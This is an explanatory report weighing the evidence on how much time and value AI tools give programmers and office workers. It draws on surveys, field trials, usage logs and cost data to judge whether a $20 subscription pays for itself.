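Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, how AI had changed their speed and the value of their work. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. For value, the median answers to three differently worded questions were between 1.4 and 2 times. Extra tasks that people take on because they have AI could explain much of that gap. Someone who spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand can report being 3.9 times as fast, even if AI did nothing for the rest of the week.

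Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed answered, and the rest of the sample came largely from METR's networks and social media, so people with strong views about AI are probably over-represented. METR's staff, who know about the first trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It found public work by only two of them and judged that both had overstated their gains.

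The respondents estimated their gain in value for March 2025 at 1.3 times. Developers in the first trial believed AI was helping them by a similar amount in the same period, but it was slowing them down.

The survey also asked how much pay people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29% of salary. METR treats this as weak evidence. Nobody had to give up any pay, an AI model estimated salaries from people's employers and locations, and some respondents offered more than their entire pay. Employees may also have answered based on the value of their work, most of which goes to their employer.

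### Counting output

Companies can count what their staff produce instead of asking them for estimates, but output can grow without a matching growth in useful work. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites records on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells tools for tracking software teams. By May 2026, the records showed individual gains, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than those gains.

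Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated what that could mean for research output. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI speeds up nothing else, a standard economic model (Cobb-Douglas) gives 8 to the power of 0.5, or about 2.8 times the output. But AI tends to write longer code for the same function, and people also use it for programs they barely need. After allowing for this, Kwa's central guess is about 2.5 times, though some colleagues at METR disagree. Either way, an eightfold rise in code doesn't mean an eightfold saving of time.

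### Letting a model read the transcripts

AI companies can also estimate time savings from users' conversations. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) used Claude to estimate, for each of 100,000 conversations, how long a competent professional would have needed without AI and how long the user had spent. By these estimates, the average task would take about 90 minutes without AI, and AI cut the time by about 80%, to 18 minutes.

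Anthropic tested the method on 1,000 software tasks with tracked times. From only a title and description of each task, Claude ranked the tasks by length nearly as well as the developers' own estimates did. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.44 with the tracked times, compared with 0.50 for the developers', where 1 would be perfect. This supports Claude's estimates of how long work takes, but the test didn't measure whether users got what they needed in 18 minutes.

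A transcript ends when the user leaves the chat, so it leaves out any checking and correcting done afterwards, as Anthropic acknowledges. In OpenAI's *GDPval*, experts took about 27% as long to review an AI draft as to do the work by hand. If checking after the chat took the same share of a 90-minute task, it would add 24 minutes and reduce the saving from 80% to 53%. People also bring Claude the tasks they expect it to do well. Someone who gets one paragraph translated five times faster may not speed up the rest of their translating by nearly as much.

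METR tried a similar method on seven of its own technical staff, using 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from January 2026. A model estimated how long the successful work would have taken by hand, and METR compared that with the time during which the person was typing messages to the agent. By this measure, the staff were between 1.5 and 13 times as fast on these tasks. The person with the largest speedup ran more than two agents at once on average.

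METR calls these figures a soft upper bound on the real gain in productivity. In most of the 34 cases where a person had also estimated how long the work would take without AI, the model's estimate was longer. In eight pull requests that one staff member reviewed, about 47% of the estimated time by hand was for extra work they would not have done without AI, so that time was not really saved. People may exaggerate their own gains, but when METR asked several of the staff at the end of the day how much faster they had been, every answer was lower than the model's estimate.

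The research group Epoch AI had three AI models estimate how long each merged pull request from 41 core contributors to the public code of OpenAI's Codex would have taken one experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, the estimates added up to more than 24 hours on 8% of contributors' active days, up from 2% a year earlier. The 2% is only two days out of 101, but the share was also low, around 1%, in the second half of 2025, when there was much more data.

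If the estimates are about right, AI seems to have provided real help, since no one can do more than 24 hours of work in a day without it. But the estimates are rough, and the highest of the three was typically 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI treats the result as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI these engineers would have built less, or built it differently.

### A test to run for a month

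A subscriber can borrow METR's design. Kling's *AI and Software Productivity* recounts how the software developer Mike Judge did so for six weeks. Judge estimated how long a task would take by hand, flipped a coin to decide whether to use AI, and recorded the start and end times. In *Where's the Shovelware?* (2025), Judge reports a median slowdown of 21% with AI, which could be due to chance. He expected to need another four months of data to know whether AI helped or hindered him.

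For someone deciding about a $20 plan, the coin should choose between the plan and the best free version.

1. Choose a kind of task that comes up often, such as client emails, spreadsheets or small bug fixes. Before each toss, write down the task and how long it should take by hand.
2. On heads, use the $20 plan. On tails, use the free version. (Someone who wants to know whether AI helps at all can do the tails by hand.)
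3. Do every task on the list. Skipping the tedious ones that come up tails would repeat the fault in METR's second trial.
4. Start the clock before writing the prompt and stop it when the work is ready to use. If an agent works alone for a while, count only the time spent instructing it, waiting idly for it and checking its work.
5. Leave each entry open for two weeks and add any time spent on errors that turn up later, including a colleague's time.
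6. Divide each task's real time by the estimate, then compare the average for heads with the average for tails.

A month of this test will detect only a large effect. METR's interval gives an idea of how much task times vary by chance, even after allowing for the developers' forecasts. If a subscriber's times vary as much, a saving of less than about a third can't be distinguished from chance with 20 tasks done with AI and 20 without. A measured saving of 10% would have an interval from 39% less time to 32% more, and ruling out zero would take more than 500 tasks. Smaller savings are detectable when the work is more uniform. If times varied only a third as much, as they might for a stack of similar invoices, 40 tasks would be enough to detect a saving of about 12%.

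The break-even time is usually smaller than that. Someone who values an hour at $30 and does 15 hours of suitable work a month needs to save 40 minutes, or 4.4% of that time, to cover the $20 fee. The test can therefore show that the plan is clearly worth it or clearly slows the user down, but it can't settle a close case. It also takes time to run. Two minutes of record-keeping on each of 40 tasks comes to 80 minutes, which at $30 an hour is worth $40, the price of two months' subscription.

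A simpler method is to write down an estimate of how long a task would take by hand, then time the task with AI. In the study by Yu and colleagues, people estimated their unaided times well but misjudged their times with AI, which this method measures directly. Those tasks took only a few minutes, and estimates for longer jobs may be less reliable. Without the coin toss and the free version, this method also measures the gain from using AI at all, rather than the extra gain from paying for it. It can therefore show that a subscription isn't paying for itself, but can't prove that it is.

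## How much do programmers gain?

Programmers took up AI tools early, and their work leaves records that researchers can count. But much of the best-known evidence concerns tools that newer ones have replaced. The 56% speedup in the 2023 trial of GitHub Copilot came from one exercise, in which 95 developers wrote a small web server, according to *Vibe Coding*. Copilot was then an autocomplete tool that suggested the next few lines as a developer typed.

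Cui and colleagues later ran field experiments with Copilot on 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers with access completed 26% more tasks. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) summarises the results as showing that junior developers accounted for most of the gain, while senior developers who already knew their code sped up little or not at all.

### Microsoft's rollout of coding agents

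The most useful evidence on agents comes from Microsoft, which offered its engineers Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI in early 2026. Programmers run both agents from the command line, a window for typing instructions to the computer. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026), a study of tens of thousands of engineers, found that those who adopted an agent merged about 24% more pull requests than they would have without it.

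The agents were not assigned at random, so the researchers had to estimate what the adopters would have done without them. They studied engineers who used either agent in the week of 5 January and had merged at least two pull requests in a four-week period before the rollout. For comparison, they sampled colleagues who never used either agent, split them at random into ten groups, and calculated each group's daily average of merged pull requests. They used data from the 461 days before the rollout to model how the adopters' output varied with those ten averages. They then used the averages from the next 115 days to predict the adopters' output without agents. The actual output was 24% above the prediction, with a 95% interval of 14.5% to 33.7%.

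This method largely removes the effects of holidays and company-wide deadlines, which affect both groups, but not the effects of something only the adopters experienced, such as a product they happened to be finishing that spring. As a check, the researchers ran the same analysis as if the rollout had happened in October 2025 and found a change of −1.1%, close to the expected zero. That makes a long-standing difference between the groups less likely, but some engineers may still have started using an agent because a busy project was starting.

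The gain also lasted. It was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, and the intervals overlap so much that the drop could be due to chance. Four months of data rule out a brief burst of enthusiasm, but not a slower decline.

Microsoft's engineers already had older versions of Copilot, including autocomplete, chat and an agent inside their code editor. The 24% is therefore a gain over other AI tools, so it is closer than most tr ​ials' results to the extra gain from paying. But the comparison wasn't with today's free versions, and Microsoft paid for the tokens. The researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns GitHub.

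### Who gained most

The researchers also compared each engineer's weeks with an agent to their weeks without one. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days, and 50% more when they used it on five or more. Some of that difference is probably due to workload, since engineers have more reasons to open an agent and more pull requests to merge in weeks when they code more.

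At three days of use a week, mid-level engineers merged about 21% more code changes. Junior engineers and senior managers gained more. The newest and longest-serving staff also gained more than those in between, although new staff may have been improving anyway as they settled in.

The gain was 25% in weeks when engineers used Copilot CLI and 11% in weeks when they used Claude Code. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that engineers may have used the two tools for different work, or that Copilot CLI may have suited Microsoft's way of working better. Either explanation would make the comparison a poor guide for an individual choosing a subscription.

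An earlier Microsoft study, *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026), controlled more thoroughly for busy weeks. It followed 16,223 engineers for 43 weeks of 2025, when most were using Copilot inside their editors. It compared each engineer's weeks at different levels of Copilot use, holding constant the hours spent in code editors and web browsers. Engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests in their heaviest weeks of Copilot use than in weeks without it.

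Most of that gain appeared well below the heaviest use. Weeks with 1 to 41 interactions (suggestions, prompts or accepted suggestions) had 21% more pull requests, weeks with 42 to 164 had 39% more, and weeks above that had 41% more. If agents followed the same pattern, a plan with a modest usage limit could provide most of the benefit, but this study measured an older kind of tool.

Heilman and colleagues tested several other explanations. If engineers were more energetic in some weeks, their use of Copilot in Word or Teams should also have predicted more pull requests, but it barely did. If a team deadline was responsible, one engineer's Copilot use should have predicted their teammates' output, but the link was only 1% to 2%. Engineers also reviewed more of their colleagues' code in weeks when they used Copilot heavily, so they weren't writing more code by reviewing less. The comparison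 still assumes that engineers didn't turn to Copilot in weeks when their tasks were easier for some unrecorded reason, and nobody can test that assumption.

### More code, and a little more software

A merged pull request can be a major feature or a corrected typo. Counting them gives more credit to people who split work into small pieces, and doesn't show whether anyone needed the changes. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tried to trace the gains further, from written code to finished software. They used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows their estimates for developers who had adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

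| What the researchers counted | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions issued to users) | 1.3 times |

Pull requests rose by 150% and releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, so extra code is a poor replacement for human attention. If the two count equally at one stage of the work, the standard formula for combining them implies that doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises the stage's output by about 21%. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

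The researchers also looked at four large app marketplaces. More new apps appeared overall from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise. A release can fix an important fault without attracting new users, so these figures may miss some of the benefit. They are still a reason to doubt that a 24% increase in pull requests adds as much value as the percentage suggests.

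### Fading gains and overloaded reviewers

Other studies have found gains that faded or moved work to someone else. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite earlier research in which open-source projects that adopted the code editor Cursor had a smaller increase in output in the second month and none by the third. They think the newer tools used at Microsoft partly explain the contrast. They also note that a project's average gain falls when less enthusiastic users join the early adopters, even if no individual's gain has faded.

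At one mid-sized software company, the gain grew slowly. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year, and gave them AI tools with no spending cap. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 802 developers there. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month to 44 by April 2026.

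The researchers measured how much each developer's output changed after they started using AI, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose use stayed the same. By that measure, AI accounts for an increase of about 46%, most of it linked to accumulated use rather than initial adoption. Heavy users roughly tripled their output, average users gained between 5% and 26%, and light users gained nothing. Productive people may use AI more, so a light user who starts using it heavily might not triple their output. Two stricter methods gave average gains of only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

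Developers gained 44% in projects started since 2022. The estimate for older projects was 12%, which could be due to chance. This fits METR's early-2025 finding that AI slowed experts down in large, long-established projects.

Meanwhile, the number of pull requests tripled but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from about 39%. Automated reviews filled much of the gap. The rate at which developers had to undo changes stayed flat, so there was no obvious collapse in quality, though some faults take longer to appear.

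A freelancer who works alone has no colleagues to take on the extra checking, and must either do it or accept the risk of skipping it.

### What a beginner may lose

People learning to program want to understand code as well as produce it, and using AI may hinder that understanding. In Shen and Tamkin's 2026 trial, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, developers who used AI while learning an unfamiliar programming library (a collection of ready-made code) understood it less well afterwards than those who didn't.

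A second randomised trial from 2026 tested whether people understand code they have just made with an agent. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a variant of noughts and crosses as a web page. They randomly gave each student either an agent that edited the code directly or a chatbot that offered only general help and snippets of up to five lines. The students then answered 12 questions about their own code and spent up to 20 minutes adding features to it without the agent.

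Students with the agent finished the first task faster and more accurately, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions, a gap researchers conventionally call large. They did slightly better at adding features, apparently because they started from more complete code, but did worse after the researchers adjusted for how good the first version was. Students preferred the agent because it was quick and easy, though they reported understanding less with it.

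Students who pasted in the task description or accepted every edit automatically tended to understand less. The students averaged more than five years of coding experience, and the test used GPT-4.1, now an old model, so the results don't show exactly what a complete beginner would lose with a current agent. In interviews for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), most junior developers likewise described learning through AI as shallower than learning by reading and trial and error.

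Suppose an agent saves a beginner five hours a month, and the beginner values an hour at $14.20, or 58% of the median US wage. The saving is worth $71. If the beginner later needs four hours of study to understand what the agent did, the net saving is one hour, worth $14.20, which is less than the $20 subscription. The subscription breaks even if the study takes about three hours and 36 minutes. Someone who only wants a working program can skip that study, but someone preparing for a job interview probably can't.

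A beginner can avoid this without giving up AI. The chatbot in Balepur and colleagues' trial left students to write the code themselves, and a learner can ask a free chatbot for the same limited kind of help. The free version may therefore be better for learning as well as cheaper.

### Does $20 cover a working month?

The studies at Microsoft and the mid-sized company measured people whose employers paid for their tokens. Someone on a $20 plan gets the same benefit only if the plan's usage limit covers a normal month of work.

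Anthropic and OpenAI publish average spending for business customers who pay by use. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code costs about $13 per developer per active day and $150 to $250 a month, and that 90% of users stay below $30 on an active day. OpenAI puts the average for Codex at $100 to $200 per developer a month. Spending has grown quickly. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively* gave averages of $6 a day and $50 to $60 a month.

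These amounts are several times the price of a $20 plan but below the monthly allowances implied by SemiAnalysis's June test, which were roughly $400 for Claude Pro and $700 for ChatGPT Plus. By those estimates, either plan would cover an average professional's monthly use.

A heavy user could still run out on Claude Pro. An allowance of $400 a month is about $92 a week, enough for five days at $13 a day but only three at $30. Developers at the company that set no cap spent an average of $856 each on Claude Code in April 2026, more than either plan's estimated allowance. Plus may cover less than it did in June, because chats with reasoning now use the same allowance as agents. A subscriber whose plan is large enough for the month can still be interrupted by the five-hour limit during an intense afternoon.

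Very light users may not need a subscription. OpenAI says a typical Codex task with GPT-6.2 Sol uses 2 to 15 credits, and CloudZero, which sells software for tracking such costs, estimates that a credit is worth about four cents. At those rates, a typical task costs about 8 to 60 cents, so someone who delegates fewer than 33 tasks a month would spend less than $20 even if every task used 15 credits.

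### A freelancer and a hobbyist

A freelancer who codes for 120 hours a month, charges fixed fees and has enough clients to fill any hour saved at $50 keeps the full value of that time, so the share kept is 1. If relying on an agent lets one extra bug reach a client every two months, and each takes two unpaid hours to fix, the expected error cost, E, is $50 a month. The break-even time is then (20 + 50) / 50, or 1.4 hours a month, which is 1.2% of the freelancer's coding time.

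A hobbyist who codes for three hours an evening, two evenings a week, spends 26 hours a month on it. If that time is worth $14.20 an hour and errors cost nothing because nobody depends on the program, the subscription breaks even when it saves 20 / 14.20 hours a month. That is also 84 minutes, but for the hobbyist it is 5.4% of the time spent coding.

The table shows three cases for the agent's effect on productivity. The most favourable uses Microsoft's 24% increase in output, which means the same work takes about 19% less time (1 − 1/1.24). The cautious case uses a fifth of the 24%, because releases rose a fifth as much as pull requests in Demirer and colleagues' data. The worst case uses the 19% slowdown from METR's early-2025 trial.

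| Assumption | Freelancer: hours saved | Freelancer: net gain a month | Hobbyist: hours saved | Hobbyist: net gain a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% more output | 23.2 | $1,091 | 5.0 | $51 |
| 4.8% more output | 5.5 | $205 | 1.2 | −$3 |
| Tasks take 19% longer | −22.8 | −$1,210 | −4.9 | −$90 |

The subscription price hardly matters for the freelancer. A $100 plan would lower each result by $80, while the best and worst cases differ by about $2,300. It matters more whether the agent will speed up the freelancer's work at all, and someone who maintains one old, familiar program has more reason to doubt that it will than someone who builds new websites.

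These figures hold only if the free version saves no time. In the cautious case, the freelancer would still break even on the $20 plan if the free version saved up to three-quarters of the 5.5 hours. But a freelancer who charges by the hour and has no other work waiting would bill less for the same job and gain only free time.

The hobbyist is much closer to breaking even. If the free version already provided 72% of the five hours in the favourable case, the hobbyist would gain nothing by paying. The hobbyist also has less time to get used to an agent, and a study by He and colleagues found that gains grew with accumulated use. Someone who programs for pleasure may not want to spend less time on it.

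A hobbyist may care more about finishing something that would otherwise have been too difficult. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026), 331 Microsoft developers described what they thought AI had made possible. 45% described doing familiar work faster, and 37% described work that had been beyond their reach. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (Quispe and Xu, 2026) found a similar pattern in the GitHub records of 5,346 developers. In the month they first used Claude Code, the average number of programming languages they worked in rose by 2.5, from 0.9. Some may have started using it because they had already chosen a project in an unfamiliar language, so Claude Code may not have caused the whole rise.

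If such a project is worth $10 a month to the hobbyist beyond what the free version would make possible, the plan has to save only 42 minutes a month to cover the other $10. The value may also come mostly in one month, as when a hobbyist has a single app to build. That hobbyist can start with the free version's limited access to Codex, then pay $20 for the month in which it runs out.

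## How much time do office workers save, and who keeps it?

Most office work is harder to count than pull requests because emails and meetings don't come in comparable units. Researchers have timed office workers on single tasks, logged their activity in email and document programs, or asked them how many hours AI saves. The resulting estimates differ widely. An employee who pays for a $20 plan also needs to know how much of the saved time goes to the employer.

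### Large savings on single tasks

In the best-known trial of AI in office writing, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave professionals short tasks typical of marketing and personnel work and let a randomly chosen half use ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users took about 17 minutes per task, 37% less than the roughly 27 minutes the others took. They typically pasted in a block of text after three minutes and spent the other 14 editing it.

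Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI tool that suggests replies. Agents with the tool resolved about 15% more problems an hour, so each problem took about 13% less time (1 − 1/1.15). Novices gained 30% or more, while the most experienced agents gained little.

Both studies used models that are now several generations old. A more recent trial comes from Figma, which sells design software. Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, tested Figma Make, which builds screen designs from a conversation. They recruited 50 product designers and 50 product managers, who decide what a digital product should do. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use the tool. All 100 participants had to make a dark version of a social media screen, add an item to a menu and build a comment window that slides open.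 A moderator stopped the clock only when the result matched a reference picture.

People with the tool took about 20% less time on average across the three tasks. Product managers cut their total time by 35%, or nearly 23 minutes. Designers cut theirs by 17%, or seven and a half minutes, but that result was barely statistically significant, and in a second analysis they saved only three minutes, which could be due to chance. The people with less design experience therefore gained most, as in the customer-support study.

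The times cover only finished tasks. On the hardest task, the tool raised the share of product managers who finished by 38 percentage points. Some of those who finished with the tool would probably have given up without it, and if they were slower than average, the comparison understates how much the tool helped. But Figma was testing its own product, and it compared the tool with no AI at all, although most participants already used AI tools daily.

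### Less time on email, as much time in meetings

Trials inside companies can show whether savings on single tasks add up over a working week. The largest one tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's email, meeting and writing programs (GitHub Copilot, for programmers, is a different product). In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) followed 7,137 workers at 66 firms for six months, with access to Copilot assigned at random. Among workers offered Copilot, the 80% who used it spent two fewer hours a week on email in the second half of the trial. They also did less work outside regular hours. The researchers found no change in how much work people did or in the mix of tasks.

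An earlier version of the paper reports that the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email before the trial, and that access to Copilot reduced this by 1.3 hours on average. If the whole reduction came from people who used Copilot in more than half of the weeks, they each saved 3.6 hours a week. They replied to about as many conversations as before (13.8 a week, compared with 14.1), so the time saved didn't come from replying less.

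Time in meetings didn't fall, although workers used Copilot more in Microsoft's meeting program than anywhere else. Dillon and colleagues suggest that people can change how they handle email on their own but need their coworkers' agreement to shorten a meeting. Few coworkers had Copilot during the trial. Workers whose close coworkers were more likely to have it showed no clearly different pattern, but even in that group, an average of only 37% of close coworkers had it.

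The trial began when Copilot was new, so today's version may save more. Microsoft has an interest in the result, and its researchers took part in the study. But the email figures come from software logs, so they don't depend on anyone's memory.

Britain's Government Digital Service gave Copilot to 20,000 civil servants for three months in late 2024, and they estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. A separate evaluation at the Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that the time saved had raised productivity.

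### What workers report in national surveys

National surveys also depend on workers' estimates, but they cover people whose employers never took part in a trial. Each quarter, Bick, Blandin and Deming estimate the share of all US work hours that AI saves (*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*). They ask people who used AI for their job in the past week how many more hours the same work would have taken without it, and they count non-users as saving zero hours. The estimate rose from 1.4% in the last quarter of 2024 to 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026.

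In that quarter, 39.2% of employed adults had used AI for work in the previous week, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* If users and non-users work equally long weeks, AI saves users about 5.5% of their hours (2.17% / 0.392), or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week.

The time saved per user has hardly grown. In November 2024 it was already 5.4% of work hours, according to the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity*. Total time saved has grown mainly because more people use AI. Better models may still have helped individual users, since people who started later probably have less use for AI and would lower the average.

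Time savings also vary widely around the average. ITIF's *Frequent Generative AI Users Report Saving Hours Weekly at Work* (2025), an American think tank's commentary on the November 2024 survey, reports that 20.5% of people who had used generative AI in the past week had saved four hours or more, compared with 33.5% of daily users. Since the survey's highest answer option is "more than four hours", the estimated average depends partly on how many hours the researchers assign to that group.

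The most thorough study, Humlum and Vestergaard's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), surveyed 25,000 workers in Denmark in late 2024. They worked in 11 occupations where chatbots should be especially useful, including office clerks, accountants, lawyers, teachers and marketing staff. Users reported saving about 3% of their working hours. That is lower than the American figure partly because the study counts anyone who has ever used a chatbot for work as a user. 64% of the workers had done so, but only 16% used a chatbot daily.

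*Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, by Suh and Oh of the Bank of Korea, found that 51.8% of Korean workers had used AI for work at some point. The paper's 3.8% time saving applies only to the 37.4% who had used AI for work in the past week. Across all workers, the saving was 1.4%. Professionals saved the most time (2.8%), followed by administrative workers (1.9%). Those two figures probably include non-users, because the groups that saved most can't both be below the users' average of 3.8%.

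The savings are more similar across the three countries when averaged over all workers: 1.4% of hours in Korea in mid-2025, 1.8% in the United States in the same quarter, and about 1.9% in the Danish occupations (3% of hours for 64% of workers).

Some other polls give far larger savings. The Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry polled 3,000 employees and found an average saving of 8.4 hours a week, according to *Generative AI cuts work hours by 17% on average* (2026), compared with about an hour and a half for the Bank of Korea's 3.8%. Suh and Oh asked people to list their main tasks and say how AI had changed the time each one took, because they expected a single question about the total to be less accurate. The samples and dates also differ, so the form of the question may not explain the whole gap.

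OpenAI's *The State of Enterprise AI* (2025) also gives a high figure. Business users of ChatGPT credited it with saving them 40 to 60 minutes on a day when they used it. In Denmark, even at workplaces that encouraged chatbots, bought them and trained staff to use them, only 19% of workers reported saving more than an hour a day. OpenAI surveyed people at companies that had chosen to buy its product, which probably have more use for it than most.

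The table converts these results to hours a month for someone who works 40 hours a week, or about 173 a month. The figures for the writing and design trials are based on a guess that a tenth of the month's work resembles the tasks in the trial.

| Evidence | Result | Hours saved per user a month |
|---|---|---|
| Writing trial, published 2023 | 37% less time per task | 6.4, if a tenth of the job is similar |
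| Customer-support study | 13% less time per problem | 22.6, if the agent does nothing else |
| Product-design trial, 2026 | 20% less time per task | 3.5, if a tenth of the job is similar |
| Copilot trial at 66 firms | 2 hours a week less on email | 8.7 |
| UK civil servants, late 2024 | 26 minutes a day, by their own estimate | 9.4 |
| US survey, spring 2026 | 5.5% of users' hours | 9.6 |
| Danish survey, late 2024 | 3% of users' hours | 5.2 |
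| Korean central bank survey, mid-2025 | 3.8% of users' hours | 6.6 |
| Korean business chamber poll, January 2026 | 8.4 hours a week | 36.4 |
| OpenAI's survey of business users, 2025 | 40 to 60 minutes per day of use | 14 to 22, if used every working day |

Excluding the Korean business poll and AI companies' surveys of their customers, the results that cover a whole working week show savings of about 5 to 10 hours a month. None of them measures how much more time people save by paying for AI instead of using a free version.

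### Why a large saving on a task becomes a small saving on a job

In the second quarter of 2026, AI assisted with 6.3% of all work hours in the United States and saved another 2.2%, according to the FRED Blog. Without AI, the assisted work would have taken 8.5 hours out of every 100 instead of 6.3, so AI cut the time for that work by about 26%. This is well within the range of the single-task trials, so the two kinds of result are consistent.

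But those assisted hours are only about 16% of a user's week (6.3 / 0.392). In a 40-hour week, a user works with AI for about 6.4 hours and saves 2.2 hours. Using AI for more tasks could therefore save as much time as a faster model would.

The share of work hours that users spend using AI is the least certain part of this calculation. The St. Louis Fed put it between 6.0% and 24.9% for November 2024. If users saved 5.4% of their work hours, AI would have cut the time for assisted work by 18% to 47%.

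The savings are also concentrated in a few tasks. Suh and Oh found that about 70% of a user's saving came from a single task. Across the 156 tasks that at least 30 people had chosen, the average saving was 1.9%. The largest was 11.8%, for problem-solving and data analysis, followed by 9.8% for preparing educational materials. Ten tasks took longer with AI, mainly ones that involved physical coordination or customer complaints.

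For an office worker with a $20 plan, one well-chosen monthly report may therefore matter more than dozens of short emails. In Korea, less experienced workers also tended to save more time. Workers with 20 fewer years of experience saved 1.9 percentage points more, a gap equal to half the average saving.

Workers use AI more when their employers promote it. At Danish workplaces that didn't encourage chatbots, provide a company version or offer training, 41% of workers had tried one for work and 7% used one daily. Where the employer did all three, 93% had tried one and 28% used one daily. Humlum and Vestergaard compared workers in the same occupation with similar age and experience, but companies that expected to gain more from AI may also have done more to promote it.

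### Where the saved time goes

An employee who saves six hours a month may use them to do other work, take more breaks or go home earlier. Only the breaks and the time at home count towards k, the share of the saved time that the employee keeps.

Suh and Oh argue that Korean workers mainly spend the time AI saves them on breaks and idle time during working hours. They asked workers to rate their current output on each task on a scale where 100 was their output before AI. Workers who had saved more time didn't report larger increases in output (the correlation was 0.008, close to zero).

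The near-zero correlation between time saved and output growth is weaker evidence than it looks, because workers estimated both numbers themselves and random errors in either would pull the correlation towards zero. It means only that people who saved more time didn't tend to report more output growth, so average output could still have changed. 36% of users reported that their output had fallen, which is hard to reconcile with a tool that saves time. Of these, 40% said they weren't yet used to AI.

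Suh and Oh's more direct evidence is that leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points as a share of users' time at work. In a 40-hour week, that is about half an hour, or a third of the hour and a half that users saved. So Korean workers seem to have kept a sizeable part of the saving as leisure, though not necessarily most of it. The rest may have gone into other tasks or shorter days.

Workers seemed to value the time they saved. Each 1% of time saved was associated with a 0.039-point rise in job satisfaction, on a scale from −5 to 5, compared with 0.007 points for each 1% of extra output. But the average saving of 3.8% corresponds to a rise of only about 0.15 points.

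The Bank of Korea's follow-up in June 2026 found that output did rise among the self-employed, professionals and heavy users of AI, according to Asia Business Daily's *Three Years After ChatGPT Launch*. The bank's explanation is that these groups have more freedom in how they work and stronger reasons to produce more. A salaried clerk with a fixed workload has little reason to use a spare half hour to produce more.

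In Denmark, by contrast, 85% of chatbot users said they spent saved time on other tasks, about 30% said they spent more time on the task that AI had sped up, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure. People could give more than one answer. If those who took more breaks or leisure saved as much time as everyone else, less than a tenth of the saved time would have gone to leisure.

The two surveys used different questions. Humlum and Vestergaard asked Danish workers directly what they did with the time they saved, and some may not have wanted to admit taking longer breaks. Suh and Oh asked Korean workers about hours at work and hours actually worked, which people may find easier to answer honestly. The Danish survey also left out most of the occupations in the Korean one. National differences in working habits could matter too, but two surveys aren't enough to show that.

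The Copilot trial provides a third estimate, from logs. People with access spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, and 0.3 of those hours (about 23%) had been outside their regular working day. Workers keep that time if no other work replaces it. Most of the rest became longer stretches of the working day without email, which may make work more pleasant but doesn't free workers to do anything else.

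These estimates suggest that a typical employee keeps between a tenth and a third of the time AI saves. The share varies a lot by job, and someone who works at home without fixed hours could keep nearly all of it.

AI could also lead people to work longer. In *AI and the Extended Workday* (2025), Jiang, Park and colleagues used American time diaries from 2004 to 2023 and found that people in occupations more exposed to AI worked longer hours and had less leisure. They argue that AI makes an hour of work more valuable and easier for employers to monitor, and that workers with little bargaining power can't keep the benefit as free time. But exposure measures whether AI could help with an occupation's tasks, not whether a particular person uses it. The diaries also end about a year after ChatGPT's release.

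The Danish study used official records of hours and pay to compare users and non-users through December 2024. It found no difference in how their recorded hours changed after ChatGPT's release, and ruled out an average effect larger than 2% in either direction. If users had turned their whole 3% saving into shorter recorded weeks, the study would have detected it. However, the records may not show when salaried staff leave early without reporting it.

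### Do employees get paid more?

An employee who gives the saved time back to the employer could still benefit through a raise, but Humlum and Vestergaard found that using chatbots had no effect on pay in Denmark, with a margin of error of about 2%. They compared how pay had changed since November 2022 for chatbot users and for similar colleagues in the same occupation who neither used chatbots nor were encouraged to. The users earned more, by about 9% if their employers encouraged chatbots and 4% if not, but these differences existed before ChatGPT did.

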